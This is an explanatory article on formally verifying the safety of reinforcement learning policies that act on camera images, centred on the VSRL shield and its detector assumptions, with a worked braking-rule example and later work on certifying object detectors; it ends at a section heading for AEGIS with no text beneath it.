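# Formal safety guarantees for reinforcement learning policies that act on images

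## Why safety is hard to prove for a policy that acts on images

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy picks an action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. An end-to-end policy is a neural network that maps raw sensor data, here camera images, directly to actions such as steering angles or motor torques. It needs no hand-built modules for finding objects and planning a path, which saves design work and computing time. But without those modules, engineers lack the intermediate quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, that conventional safety arguments depend on. Researchers have several partial answers to whether anyone can still prove that such a policy never enters an unsafe state during or after training.

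The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes early reward worth more than late reward. A policy, written π, assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to whatever input it receives. In textbook problems that input is the state itself. A robot with a camera instead receives an image, which reveals only part of the true state, meaning the physical positions and speeds. The model then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state.

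Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, write the whole cycle in one line:

x′ = f(x, π(o(x)))

Here x is the true state, o turns the state into an image, π turns the image into an action, and f, the dynamics, gives the next state x′. This repeated cycle is called the closed loop. For many vehicles and robots, physics gives a decent formula for f, and every weight in the network π can be inspected. The difficult part is o. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that f is known and o is unknown. It also lets the image depend on a hidden variable for conditions such as lighting, so one state has many possible images.

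### Three requirements that all go by the name of safety

Let S be the safe set, meaning the set of true states that meet the safety requirement, for example all states in which the robot touches nothing. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to turn such a set, or a cost for leaving it, into a constraint on learning, and three of them are relevant here.

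A hard constraint allows no violation at any step:

P(xₜ ∈ S) = 1 for every step t

A chance constraint allows a violation in a small share of episodes, at most δ:

P(xₜ ∈ S for all t up to the horizon T) ≥ 1 − δ

A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, attaches a cost c to each step and keeps the expected total under a budget d, with a discount factor γ:

E[Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

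Expected cost and the probability of violation can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1, with no discounting. A policy that enters the unsafe region in 1 per cent of episodes and stays there for 50 steps each time has an expected cost of 0.5. A second policy that enters the region in 40 per cent of episodes, for a single step each time, has an expected cost of 0.4. An expected-cost budget of 0.45 would allow only the second policy, while a 5 per cent limit on the probability of violation would allow only the first.

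The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, and Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace chance constraints with cost budgets. Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps within a budget of δ therefore guarantees a chance constraint of δ. A policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed the budget, however, so Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the formulations are not equivalent. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the constraint on cumulative cost as the more lenient of the two, which is true for generous budgets but not for a budget of δ, where it is stricter.

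*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that most constrained-MDP methods nonetheless use a budget on cumulative cost. They do so for convenience, since the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward and an algorithm can combine the two in a single weighted sum. Ma and colleagues think such a constraint is often too soft for strict safety.

A constrained MDP with a budget of zero imposes a hard constraint in theory, because the number of violations is never negative, so its expected value is zero only if violations have probability zero. But the algorithm estimates that expectation from sampled episodes. A thousand episodes without a violation are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a violation in about one episode in 330. No finite number of violation-free episodes brings that figure to zero, so a hard constraint requires a proof about the system.

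### The vocabulary of the proofs

A state can be safe now and still make a crash unavoidable, as when a car is one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second. Proofs therefore use an invariant, which is a subset of the safe set that contains every starting state and that no permitted action can leave. If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the states in which its distance to the wall exceeds its stopping distance (10 metres at a speed of 10 metres per second) form such a set, provided that the controller brakes in time. By induction, the car then never hits the wall.

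A shield is a run-time component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that fail the check. Formally, it maps each state to a set of permitted actions. An invariant defines a shield that permits an action only if the next state stays inside the invariant. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses a probabilistic version, which permits an action if the probability that the next state is inside the invariant is above a threshold.

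The reachable set contains all states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, so verification tools compute an outer bound, a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the outer bound contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the bound may be loose. A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its stated assumptions hold. A sound method may still fail to prove that a safe system is safe, and this happens often with image policies.

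A world model is a learned network that encodes observations into a compact latent state and predicts how that state changes under actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a physics simulator in a way that matters for proofs. A simulator can have explicit validity assumptions that an engineer can examine, whereas a learned model relies on its training data and on the hope that it generalises.

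### What the camera does to a proof

Safety depends on the system's true state, but the policy acts on images, and no exact formula links the two. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) state in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can guarantee safety without some assumption about how the vision system fails. They assume a limit on an object detector's position error and acknowledge that no method exists to verify it. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, still found no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images a system might encounter. Researchers connect images to states using either a detector that extracts a symbolic state, such as a list of object positions, or an image generator that stands in for the camera. If the detector or generator is itself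 a trained network, the proof also depends on an assumption about that network.

Images are also much larger than the states they show. Acrobot, a standard test problem with a two-link swinging arm, has four state variables: two angles and two angular velocities. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. Dividing each state variable into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells, which a computer can work through. Even if each number in the image could take only two values, the number of possible images would have 3,700 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera would record, and a policy may do anything on noise. A safety claim about every possible image is therefore too large to check, and it is probably false as well. The verifier needs the small subset of images that real states can produce, and describing that subset requires describing o.

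Standard tools for verifying neural networks define a set of images by taking one image and letting every pixel vary by a small amount. This works well for sensor noise but poorly for movement, because a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, as Estornell and colleagues point out. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the scene contains a sharp edge between black and white. If the camera shifts by one pixel, the pixels along that edge jump from 0 to 1. To include the shifted image, the tolerance must be 1 for every pixel, which admits every possible image.

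The errors compound each time the loop runs. For example, suppose a system has one state variable x, its next state is x + u, and the policy chooses u = −x/2, so that the true state halves at every step. Start from x between −1 and 1. A crude verifier bounds the action separately, finds u between −1/2 and 1/2, and adds the two ranges to get a next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the true range is about ±0.001, but the computed bound is about ±58. The bound grows because the verifier loses the link between the state and the action taken in that state, which is very easy to do when the policy acts on a camera image. Better methods keep that link in the form of linear bounds and add less error per step, but they still add some. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that, because of this accumulation, existing methods verify a smaller region the more often a controller acts, although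 more frequent control normally means better control.

The discussion so far concerns one fixed network. Training changes the network's weights with every update, and a proof about one set of weights does not apply to the next. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) require every policy in the training sequence π₁, …, πₙ to satisfy the safety constraint, including the early ones that act almost at random. Verifying each policy separately would take one proof per update. A shield avoids this by restricting the actions a policy can take. Carr and colleagues build on a theorem that any policy that picks only permitted actions is safe. Hunt and colleagues get the same result by treating the shield as part of the environment, so that unsafe actions are unavailable and every policy is safe whatever its weights.

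The shield's proof still depends on a model of the environment. When the requirement is only to avoid bad states, Carr and colleagues need a model that includes every transition the real system can make. The model's probabilities may be wrong, but the guarantee no longer holds if a transition is missing.

Constrained training offers a weaker form of safety during learning. Mestres and colleagues prove that, from a safe starting policy, the constraint holds up to a small error through K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the failure probability allowed for each update. The constraint may limit an expected cost or a probability of violation, so it is not a hard constraint. The number of episodes required per update grows in proportion to the number of policy weights. For a million weights, gradient estimates with entries between −1 and 1, an error tolerance of 0.1 and δ̄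 of one in ten thousand, their formula gives about five billion episodes per update. They deployed policies from this method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the theory's assumptions.

### Two states, one image

Better tools and faster computers might overcome the difficulties so far, but they cannot help when two situations produce the same image and require different actions. Suppose a vehicle is moving down a corridor too fast to stop and reaches one of two forks, A or B, where its camera delivers exactly the same image. A pit lies out of sight on the right at fork A and on the left at fork B, so the only safe action is to go left at A and right at B.

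A deterministic policy whose only input is that image returns the same action at both forks. If the action is left, the vehicle falls at fork B, and if it is right, the vehicle falls at fork A. Neither training nor a larger network can change this. A shield with the same single input also fails because no action is safe at both forks, so it must either permit an action that is fatal at one of them or block every action. If the policy is randomised and goes left with probability p, the vehicle falls with probability 1 − p at fork A and p at fork B, so the probability of falling is at least one half at one of the forks.

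A policy can meet one of the weaker requirements without solving the problem. If fork B comes up in one episode in a hundred, a policy that always turns left meets a chance constraint of 1 per cent, even though it violates the hard constraint every time it reaches fork B.

Different states can look the same to a policy, a problem known as perceptual aliasing. *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) defines its exact form as two different scenes that can produce the same noise-free observation. For example, a single still image of the Acrobot arm shows both angles but neither velocity, so an arm swinging left looks the same as one swinging right. Shields for imperfect perception can also find no action to allow. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls states where this happens "stuck" if they are not yet unsafe. No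 lower bound on safety is available in stuck states, and the safety theorem assumes that the shielded system cannot reach them.

A shield with memory can distinguish the two forks. Suppose the vehicle passes an orange sign on the way to fork A and a blue one on the way to fork B (Carr and colleagues use a similar pair of colours). The shield can then track the belief support, which is the set of all states compatible with the observations and actions so far. After an orange sign, that set contains only fork A, and the shield permits a left turn. Without a sign, the set contains both forks and no action is safe, but the shield can still keep the vehicle out of the corridor, because it permits an action only if a safe continuation exists from every belief support that might follow. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) traces both remedies, avoiding ambiguous states and giving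 the agent a short-term memory, to work of the early 1990s.

Earlier observations often provide only suggestive evidence of the current state. Scarbro and Mangal work through a case with two states in which the shield's initial probability for state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the updated probability of state 1 is 7/13, or about 0.54. With a safety threshold of 0.6, the shield blocks an action that is safe only in state 1. If the state does not change and the same observation arrives again, the worst case rises to about 0.67 and the shield allows the action. Remembering more such observations moves the worst case closer to 1, but it never reaches 1, so this kind of evidence can support a chance constraint but not a hard one.

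Another sensor can make the two states look different. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a learned safety filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only a colour camera, the filter failed in 85 per cent of trials. With a colour and an infrared camera, it succeeded in all 20. Twenty successes are not a guarantee, since a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent could plausibly produce them, but the contrast is large, because temperature hardly shows in a colour image. They also report that using the infrared camera only during training made the filter safer, but more cautious. That can work only where the colour image carries some trace of the heat, such as visibly melted wax, so it could not help at the fork.

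Aliasing can also arise in the software, even when the camera images differ. An encoder that compresses images may assign similar codes to a safe situation and a dangerous one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) divides latent spaces into cells and counts how often this happens. In the latent space of a planner trained without safety labels, about 96 per cent of safe transitions shared a cell with a hazard. In a latent space trained only on the safety labels, the share was about 45 per cent. At an equal rate of missed hazards, a filter built on this second space refused about half as many safe actions as one built on the planner's.

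### Enforcing safety at run time or verifying it in advance

Run-time enforcement controls which commands reach the motors, without proving the policy itself safe. At every step, the shield needs an estimate of the safety-relevant state, a model of where each action leads, and at least one action it can permit, all within the time between two decisions. Its advantage is that it covers training from the first step. Ma and colleagues object that methods of this kind only accept or reject proposed actions and prove nothing about the controller. This seems a minor problem while the shield stays on, because the policy never acts alone, but it becomes serious once the shield is switched off. Carr and colleagues found in experiments that agents could stay safe after the shield was gradually removed, but their theorems no longer apply once it is gone.

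Verification in advance takes a finished policy with fixed weights and bounds the reachable set of the whole closed loop, including image formation. The system then needs no state estimator or override during operation. But the proof requires a usable description of o, and it holds only for those weights and the starting states analyzed, often for a limited number of steps. It does not cover training. If a real image falls outside the description, no other component is there to prevent an accident.

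Verification in advance does not always deliver a hard constraint either. Ma and colleagues require safety for every image their generator can produce, but check it only from a random sample of N starting states. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of starting states that are safe is at least the verified fraction of the sample minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). If all of 1,000 sampled states pass the check, then with 95 per cent confidence at least 95.7 per cent of starting states are safe over the chosen horizon. This result assumes that the generator can come within a fixed distance of every image the real camera could record.

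## An object detector with a proved safety monitor: VSRL

Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL) is a shield for policies that act on camera images. At each step, an object detector (a separately trained neural network) locates hazards in the image. VSRL then uses a formula from a computer-checked proof to test whether the policy's proposed action is safe given those positions. If the action fails the test, VSRL substitutes a randomly chosen safe one. The policy remains an ordinary end-to-end network. Hunt and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2020 and presented a revised version at a conference on hybrid systems in 2021. The versions differ in one set of results, one theorem and their assessment of the method's assumptions.

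### The methods VSRL builds on

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield before training starts. They write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. They combine this rule with a model of the environment to form a game in which the environment may make the worst possible move at every turn. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the system can always avoid a violation, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system inside that set. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses or correct its choice afterwards. The model can be coarse and has only finitely many states, but it must cover everything the real environment can do.

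*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) handles the continuous motion of vehicles with a method called Justified Speculative Control. The method derives two run-time checks from a proof about differential equations. A controller monitor checks whether the proof covers a proposed action, and a model monitor checks whether the last observed movement fits the equations. If the movement does not fit, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may speculate by trying any action.

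They tried this on a simulated cruise-control task in which a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, an ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting states, and a policy trained with the monitors crashed from none. But the second policy was not very useful, because it lost the leading car from 12,375 of those states. When Fulton and Platzer violated the model's assumptions by randomly shifting the car's position in 5 per cent of steps, the policy trained with the monitors crashed from five starting states.

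Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent observes the entire state directly, but an agent with only a camera must work out positions from pixels. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) made a first attempt at this on the Atari game Road Runner in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their program found the dangerous objects by comparing parts of the screen with stored pictures, and a monitor then checked their positions. They left open how to ensure that the vision system is reliable. VSRL replaces the stored pictures with a trained detector.

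### The detector

VSRL's detector follows the CenterNet design. It divides the image into cells four pixels wide and estimates, for each cell and each kind of object, the probability that an object of that kind has its centre there. It reports an object wherever this probability reaches 0.5 and no neighbouring cell has a higher one. Another output corrects the object's position within the cell. The result is the symbolic state, a list of object types and coordinates.

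Training the detector requires one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random positions, with flips and rotations, so their positions are known exactly and nobody has to label the images. It generates new images for every training batch, 20,000 in each round of training. The detector is trained before the agent takes its first action, so this training involves no risk. But the pasted images resemble the camera's images only if the real scene also consists of familiar objects on a familiar background. The simple two-dimensional test environments meet this condition far better than a street would.

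The detector only has to find the objects that matter for safety. In one of the test games, the agent collects X marks and avoids O marks. The detector locates the agent and the O marks, and the policy learns about the X marks from the pixels. VSRL keeps the policy end-to-end so that the reward can depend on things that nobody has modelled or labelled, while the proof deals only with a few positions and speeds.

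### The logic and the braking rule

The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix separate decisions with continuous motion. It describes such a system as a small program, called a hybrid program, built from these parts:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including none |
| x := θ | Set x to the value θ |
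| x := * | Set x to any real number |
| ?F | Stop this run unless F is true |
| {x′ = θ & F} | Let x change at the rate θ for as long as F stays true |
| [α]φ | φ is true in every state that α can reach |

The statement that VSRL needs has the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

Here init describes the starting states, ctrl the permitted decisions, plant the physical motion and safe the safety requirement. The formula means that if the system starts in init and alternates between permitted decisions and physical motion any number of times, it reaches only safe states. The ctrl part limits the policy's decisions without specifying the policy itself. For example, it might require the vehicle to brake near a hazard and allow any decision elsewhere, so a single proof covers infinitely many policies.

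KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks such proofs mechanically. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, so people usually have to guide the prover. Each new type of environment also needs its own model and proof. Hunt and colleagues reuse two models that other researchers had verified, one for cruise control and one for ground robots that avoid obstacles.

Their introductory example is a vehicle moving in a straight line towards a fixed obstacle. Let d be the detected distance to the obstacle ahead, v the speed, a the chosen acceleration, B the strongest possible braking, T the longest time between two decisions and ε a margin for detection error. This section uses d instead of the printed x − o, the vehicle's position minus the obstacle's, because with forward motion x − o has the wrong sign and puts the obstacle behind the vehicle. Fulton and colleagues print a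 similar rule, for a car approaching a stop sign, with the correct sign.

An action is safe if the vehicle can carry it out for the full time T and still stop before the obstacle by braking as hard as possible. During the interval the vehicle travels vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + aT)²/(2B). The condition is therefore

d − ε > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)

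Multiplying by 2B gives

2B(d − ε) > 2BvT + BaT² + v² + 2avT + a²T²

The terms other than v² share the factor a + B, so the condition becomes

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

Take a speed of 2 metres per second, half a second between decisions, maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.3 metres. The monitor then requires these distances:

| Action | Acceleration a (m/s²) | Detected distance must exceed |
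|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 2 | 2.675 m |
| Coast | 0 | 1.8 m |
| Brake fully | −4 | 0.8 m |

The derivation assumes that the vehicle does not stop before the interval ends. At 0.5 metres per second, gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared stops the vehicle in a quarter of a second over a distance of 0.0625 metres, but the formula requires only 0.031 metres beyond the margin. A correct monitor needs a separate case for actions that stop the vehicle within the interval, and the printed example lacks one. The cruise-control and navigation experiments rely on the previously verified models, not on this example.

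Checking an action at run time takes very little time because it only requires evaluating an inequality. Detection is slower, and Hunt and colleagues put CenterNet's speed at between 52 and 142 images per second. At 52 images per second, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels about 4 centimetres while the detector processes an image, and the margin must also cover that distance.

### What happens to a blocked action

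When the monitor blocks an action, VSRL picks one of the permitted actions uniformly at random. Suppose the policy accelerates with probability 0.5, coasts with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.2, and the monitor blocks accelerating. VSRL splits the blocked 0.5 equally between the other two actions, so the vehicle coasts with probability 0.55 and brakes with probability 0.45.

VSRL replaces the action outside the agent. The training algorithm records that the policy proposed to accelerate, and then records the result. Rescaling the two remaining probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 instead would mean that the actions no longer came from the distribution that the policy learned, and Hunt and colleagues warn that this may interfere with training.

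With a fixed replacement, such as always braking, proposing a blocked acceleration would have the same effect as proposing to brake, so the policy would have no reason to stop proposing blocked actions. Random replacement should discourage such proposals. The average result of the permitted actions is never better than the result of the best one, so the policy does at least as well by proposing the best one itself. Hunt and colleagues expect the same effect because the results of random replacement vary more, but variance alone does not matter to a policy that maximises expected reward. Penalising every blocked proposal is another option, but when Fulton and colleagues tried this in their earlier system, performance fell and the agent did not learn to stay away from unsafe states.

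The replacement rule amounts to a new environment, which Hunt and colleagues call a refinement of the original. Permitted actions have the same effects and rewards in both. In the refined environment, a blocked action has the average effect and the average reward of the permitted ones. Two facts connect the environments:

- A safe policy never proposes a blocked action, so it earns the same expected reward in both.
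- Every policy in the refined environment has a safe counterpart in the original that behaves identically. To construct it, one divides the blocked probability among the permitted actions, as in the example above.

The best policy in the refined environment has a safe counterpart in the original, and that counterpart is optimal among the safe policies. If another safe policy earned more reward in the original environment, it would also earn more in the refined one, which contradicts the choice of the best policy. An ordinary, unconstrained reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore search the refined environment without handling safety separately.

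In this theorem, a policy is safe if the monitor allows all its actions. At a distance of 2.5 metres, a vehicle that knew its exact position could safely accelerate, since it needs only 2.375 metres, but the monitor adds its margin and blocks the action. The best policy in the theorem is therefore the best of those the monitor allows. The theorem also assumes that each image captures the complete state, although a still image does not show speed.

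The preprint also claims that any algorithm that converges to the best policy in the original environment will converge to the best safe policy when combined with VSRL. That does not follow from the argument above, because an algorithm might converge in one environment but not in another. The 2021 version keeps the result about optimal policies but states that an algorithm's convergence guarantees carry over only if they do not rely on special properties of the original environment.

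### Four assumptions and a proof by induction

The safety theorem has four assumptions:

1. The detector reports every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position.
2. Every starting state is safe, and after any sequence of safe actions at least one safe action is still available.
3. The model of the motion is complete. If the environment can move from one image to another, plant allows the move between the corresponding detected states.
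4. The model of the controller is complete in the same sense. The decisions that the agent actually carries out are among those that ctrl allows.

The proof in KeYmaera X supplies an invariant, a formula J that every round of ctrl and plant preserves. In the braking example, J is 2B(d − ε) > v², which means that full braking would still stop the vehicle in time.

The rest of the proof is by induction. The first detected state satisfies init and therefore J. If the detected state at some step satisfies J, the next one does too, because the monitor lets through only actions that ctrl allows and, by the third assumption, the next detected state is one that plant can reach. Every detected state is therefore safe, however long the run. The argument does not depend on the policy's weights, so it holds throughout training.

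An engineer can inspect the starting states, and the monitor enforces the fourth assumption by design. A proof can show that a safe action always remains available in the model, as full braking does in the example. The motion model is harder to confirm. On a wet road, the strongest braking might be 3 metres per second squared instead of 4. Suppose the vehicle is 2.7 metres from the obstacle, moving at 2 metres per second, and the monitor permits it to accelerate. Half a second later it is 1.45 metres away and moving at 3 metres per second, but it needs 1.5 metres to stop.

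VSRL uses the controller monitor from Justified Speculative Control but not the model monitor. The model monitor would not have prevented this crash either, because every observed movement fits the equations until the vehicle first brakes hard, and by then it is too late to stop.

### From the detected state to the true state

The theorem guarantees that the detected state is always safe, but a detector that always reported an empty road could meet that guarantee while the vehicle drove into a wall. The first assumption connects the detected state to the true one. In the braking example, the detected positions of the vehicle and the obstacle are each wrong by at most ε/2, so the distance between them is wrong by at most ε. If the detected distance is always greater than ε, the true distance is always greater than zero. If each position could be wrong by ε, the margin would have to be 2ε.

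The induction does not use the first assumption, and the permitted detection errors can violate the third. Suppose the detector correctly reads 2.7 metres and the vehicle accelerates for half a second as before. It is now 1.45 metres from the obstacle at 3 metres per second, and the monitor permits full braking only if the detected distance exceeds 1.425 metres. If the detector reads 1.35 metres, its error is 0.1 metres, within the permitted 0.3. But the equations of motion do not allow a drop from 2.7 to 1.35 metres, so the third assumption fails. The second fails too, because the monitor blocks every action, including full braking.

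In this example, making the vehicle brake fully whenever no action passes the monitor solves the problem. The proof can then use induction on the true distance. Whenever the monitor permits an action, the true distance is at least d − ε, so the vehicle can carry out the action and still stop. If the monitor permits nothing, the previous step has left enough room to brake. The proof then needs equations only for the vehicle's real motion, not for the fluctuations in the detector's readings. It also needs one fixed action that is safe in every state that satisfies the invariant. Braking to a halt is safe in front of a fixed obstacle, but not necessarily on a railway crossing.

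### The experiments

Hunt and colleagues tested VSRL in four simulated environments:

- XO is a simple game in which the agent gains one point for each X it collects, loses one point for each O it touches and pays 0.01 points per step.
- In cruise control, a car must follow another at a set distance without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- In goal finding, the agent must reach a target without touching any obstacle, and a collision ends the episode. It resembles a task in OpenAI's Safety Gym benchmark but has simpler physics.
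- In pointmesses, the agent earns reward for clearing up objects called pointmesses before it reaches a goal. Hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new pointmesses, so the agent can earn extra reward by causing a mess and then cleaning it up.

The table compares VSRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. VSRL runs the same algorithm behind its shield. The table gives total unsafe actions and final reward, each as a median of at least four runs.

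| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO (2020 preprint) | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| XO (2021 version) | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

Of the four rows, only the one for XO changed between the two versions. In the preprint, PPO and VSRL earn the same reward in that game, but in the 2021 version VSRL earns 45 per cent more.

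Hunt and colleagues report that VSRL encountered no unsafe states in any environment, so the median of zero over four runs does not hide a run with violations. The clear contrast with PPO shows that the shield works when its assumptions hold or nearly hold. PPO has no safety mechanism, so the comparison does not show whether VSRL is better than other safe methods.

The reward figures are weaker evidence, given the small number of runs. In cruise control, where safe behaviour also tends to earn more reward, VSRL earned almost twice as much as PPO. In goal finding and pointmesses, both agents struggled to learn the task, so their nearly equal rewards are little evidence of how much the shield would reduce a competent agent's reward. This matters most in pointmesses, which Hunt and colleagues designed to reward unsafe behaviour. Final rewards there were negative with and without the shield.

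### A missed object and a wrong speed

The preprint describes all four assumptions as "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". In the 2021 version, Hunt and colleagues call the first one strong. They say that there is no way to verify it and no compelling evidence that modern detectors fail only through bounded errors. They keep it because small position errors are among the most common failures. The later description is more accurate, since detectors also miss objects altogether.

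The margin ε gives no protection against a missed object. Suppose the vehicle is 2 metres from an obstacle and moving at 2 metres per second. If the detector finds the obstacle, the monitor blocks accelerating, which needs 2.675 metres, and permits coasting. If the detector gives the obstacle a probability of 0.49 in a single image, just below its threshold of 0.5, it leaves the obstacle off its list. The monitor then has no inequality to check for that obstacle and permits every action.

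If the policy accelerates, half a second later the vehicle is 0.75 metres from the obstacle, moving at 3 metres per second, and needs 1.125 metres to stop. Even if the detector finds the obstacle in every later image and the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, the vehicle still hits the obstacle at about 1.7 metres per second. One missed image out of thousands is therefore enough to cause a collision. A larger ε would not help, because the monitor applies the margin only to objects on the list.

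Lowering the detection threshold would reduce misses but produce more false detections. A false obstacle directly in front of the vehicle can block every action, violating the second assumption. Defaulting to full braking would keep the vehicle safe in this case but cause unnecessary stops.

The guarantee also depends on sensors other than the camera. In every environment except XO, Hunt and colleagues assume that separate sensors measure the agent's speed and heading. They consider this reasonable, and many real vehicles have such sensors. But the braking rule has no margin for errors in speed. If the sensor reads 2 metres per second when the true speed is 2.5, the monitor permits the vehicle to accelerate when it is 2.7 metres from an obstacle. Half a second later, the vehicle is 1.2 metres from the obstacle and moving at 3.5 metres per second, and it needs 1.53 metres to stop. A designer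 could add a speed margin, like the distance margin, if a reliable bound on the sensor's error is known. Some control barrier functions similarly allow for perception error.

### Later attempts to certify detectors

Hunt and colleagues suggest applying tools from adversarial robustness to VSRL's detector. Adversarial robustness is the study of small input changes that mislead a network. Researchers have since tried to prove that object detectors resist such changes. Each proof covers a set of images close to a particular image. VSRL's first assumption is much broader, because it concerns every image the camera might record.

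*VerifIoU* (2024) presents a method for a network that draws a single box around a runway. The method bounds how much small changes to the image can reduce the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This bound also limits the position error, though often loosely. For example, a box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width still has an overlap of 0.5. The method does not yet cover the step in which ordinary detectors discard duplicate boxes, or popular detectors such as the YOLO family.

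*ROSAR* (2024) studies YOLOX, an object detector, on sonar images. It requires that no noise within a given limit change the predicted class or cause a missed object by pushing a detection below its confidence threshold. *ROSAR* describes formal verification of networks this size as infeasible in most cases and instead uses adversarial attacks, which search for noise that breaks the requirement. Finding such noise proves that the detector is vulnerable, but failing to find any does not prove that it is safe.

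Verification tools can handle detectors if the networks are small enough. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark based on an older YOLO model, with a much smaller core network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. A tool must prove that at least one predicted box still identifies the object after any change to the pixels within a set bound. This is close to what VSRL's monitor needs to avoid missing an obstacle, but the benchmark's images have only about 2,700 pixels, compared with about two million in a high-definition video frame.

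The result closest to VSRL's first assumption is in *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026), which verifies a network that locates 23 keypoints, or specific points, on a parked aeroplane in an image. A second program uses these keypoints to calculate the aeroplane's position relative to the camera. The verification method is sound and, like VSRL's assumption, bounds the difference between the predicted and correct coordinates. It considers all 23 keypoints together because the position calculation can tolerate some combinations of errors better than others.

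Each test starts from a photograph and up to four copies of it, each with one added object, such as a person or a vehicle. The proof covers every weighted average of these images. At full tolerance, the calculated orientation may be wrong by up to 10 degrees about each axis, and the calculated position by up to 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. For the cases with four copies, the table shows the share in which the method proved the requirement and the share in which 100 random samples produced no violation.

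| Tolerance | Objects beside the aeroplane: proved | No violation in samples | Objects overlapping the aeroplane: proved | No violation in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.0% | 100% | 51.6% | 100% |
| Half | 98.0% | 100% | 46.8% | 100% |
| One fifth | 62.1% | 99.5% | 20.9% | 89.0% |
| One tenth | 7.2% | 90.7% | 1.9% | 67.9% |

An earlier method, which checked each keypoint separately, proved 53 per cent and 31 per cent at full tolerance and nothing at half tolerance or below. Luo and Liu's method is a considerable advance, but its success rate falls steeply as the required precision approaches what a vehicle near an obstacle would need. Loose bounds cause part of the gap between the proofs and the samples, and rare failures that 100 samples missed may cause another part.

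The network has about 657,000 weights and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, while the original photographs measure 1,920 by 1,200. The sets of images are also narrow. Weighted averages of a photograph and a copy with an added truck show the truck in one fixed place, at varying degrees of transparency, so a proof for that set does not cover a truck that moves even a metre.

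## Geometric safety layers for vision-language-action robots: AEGIS

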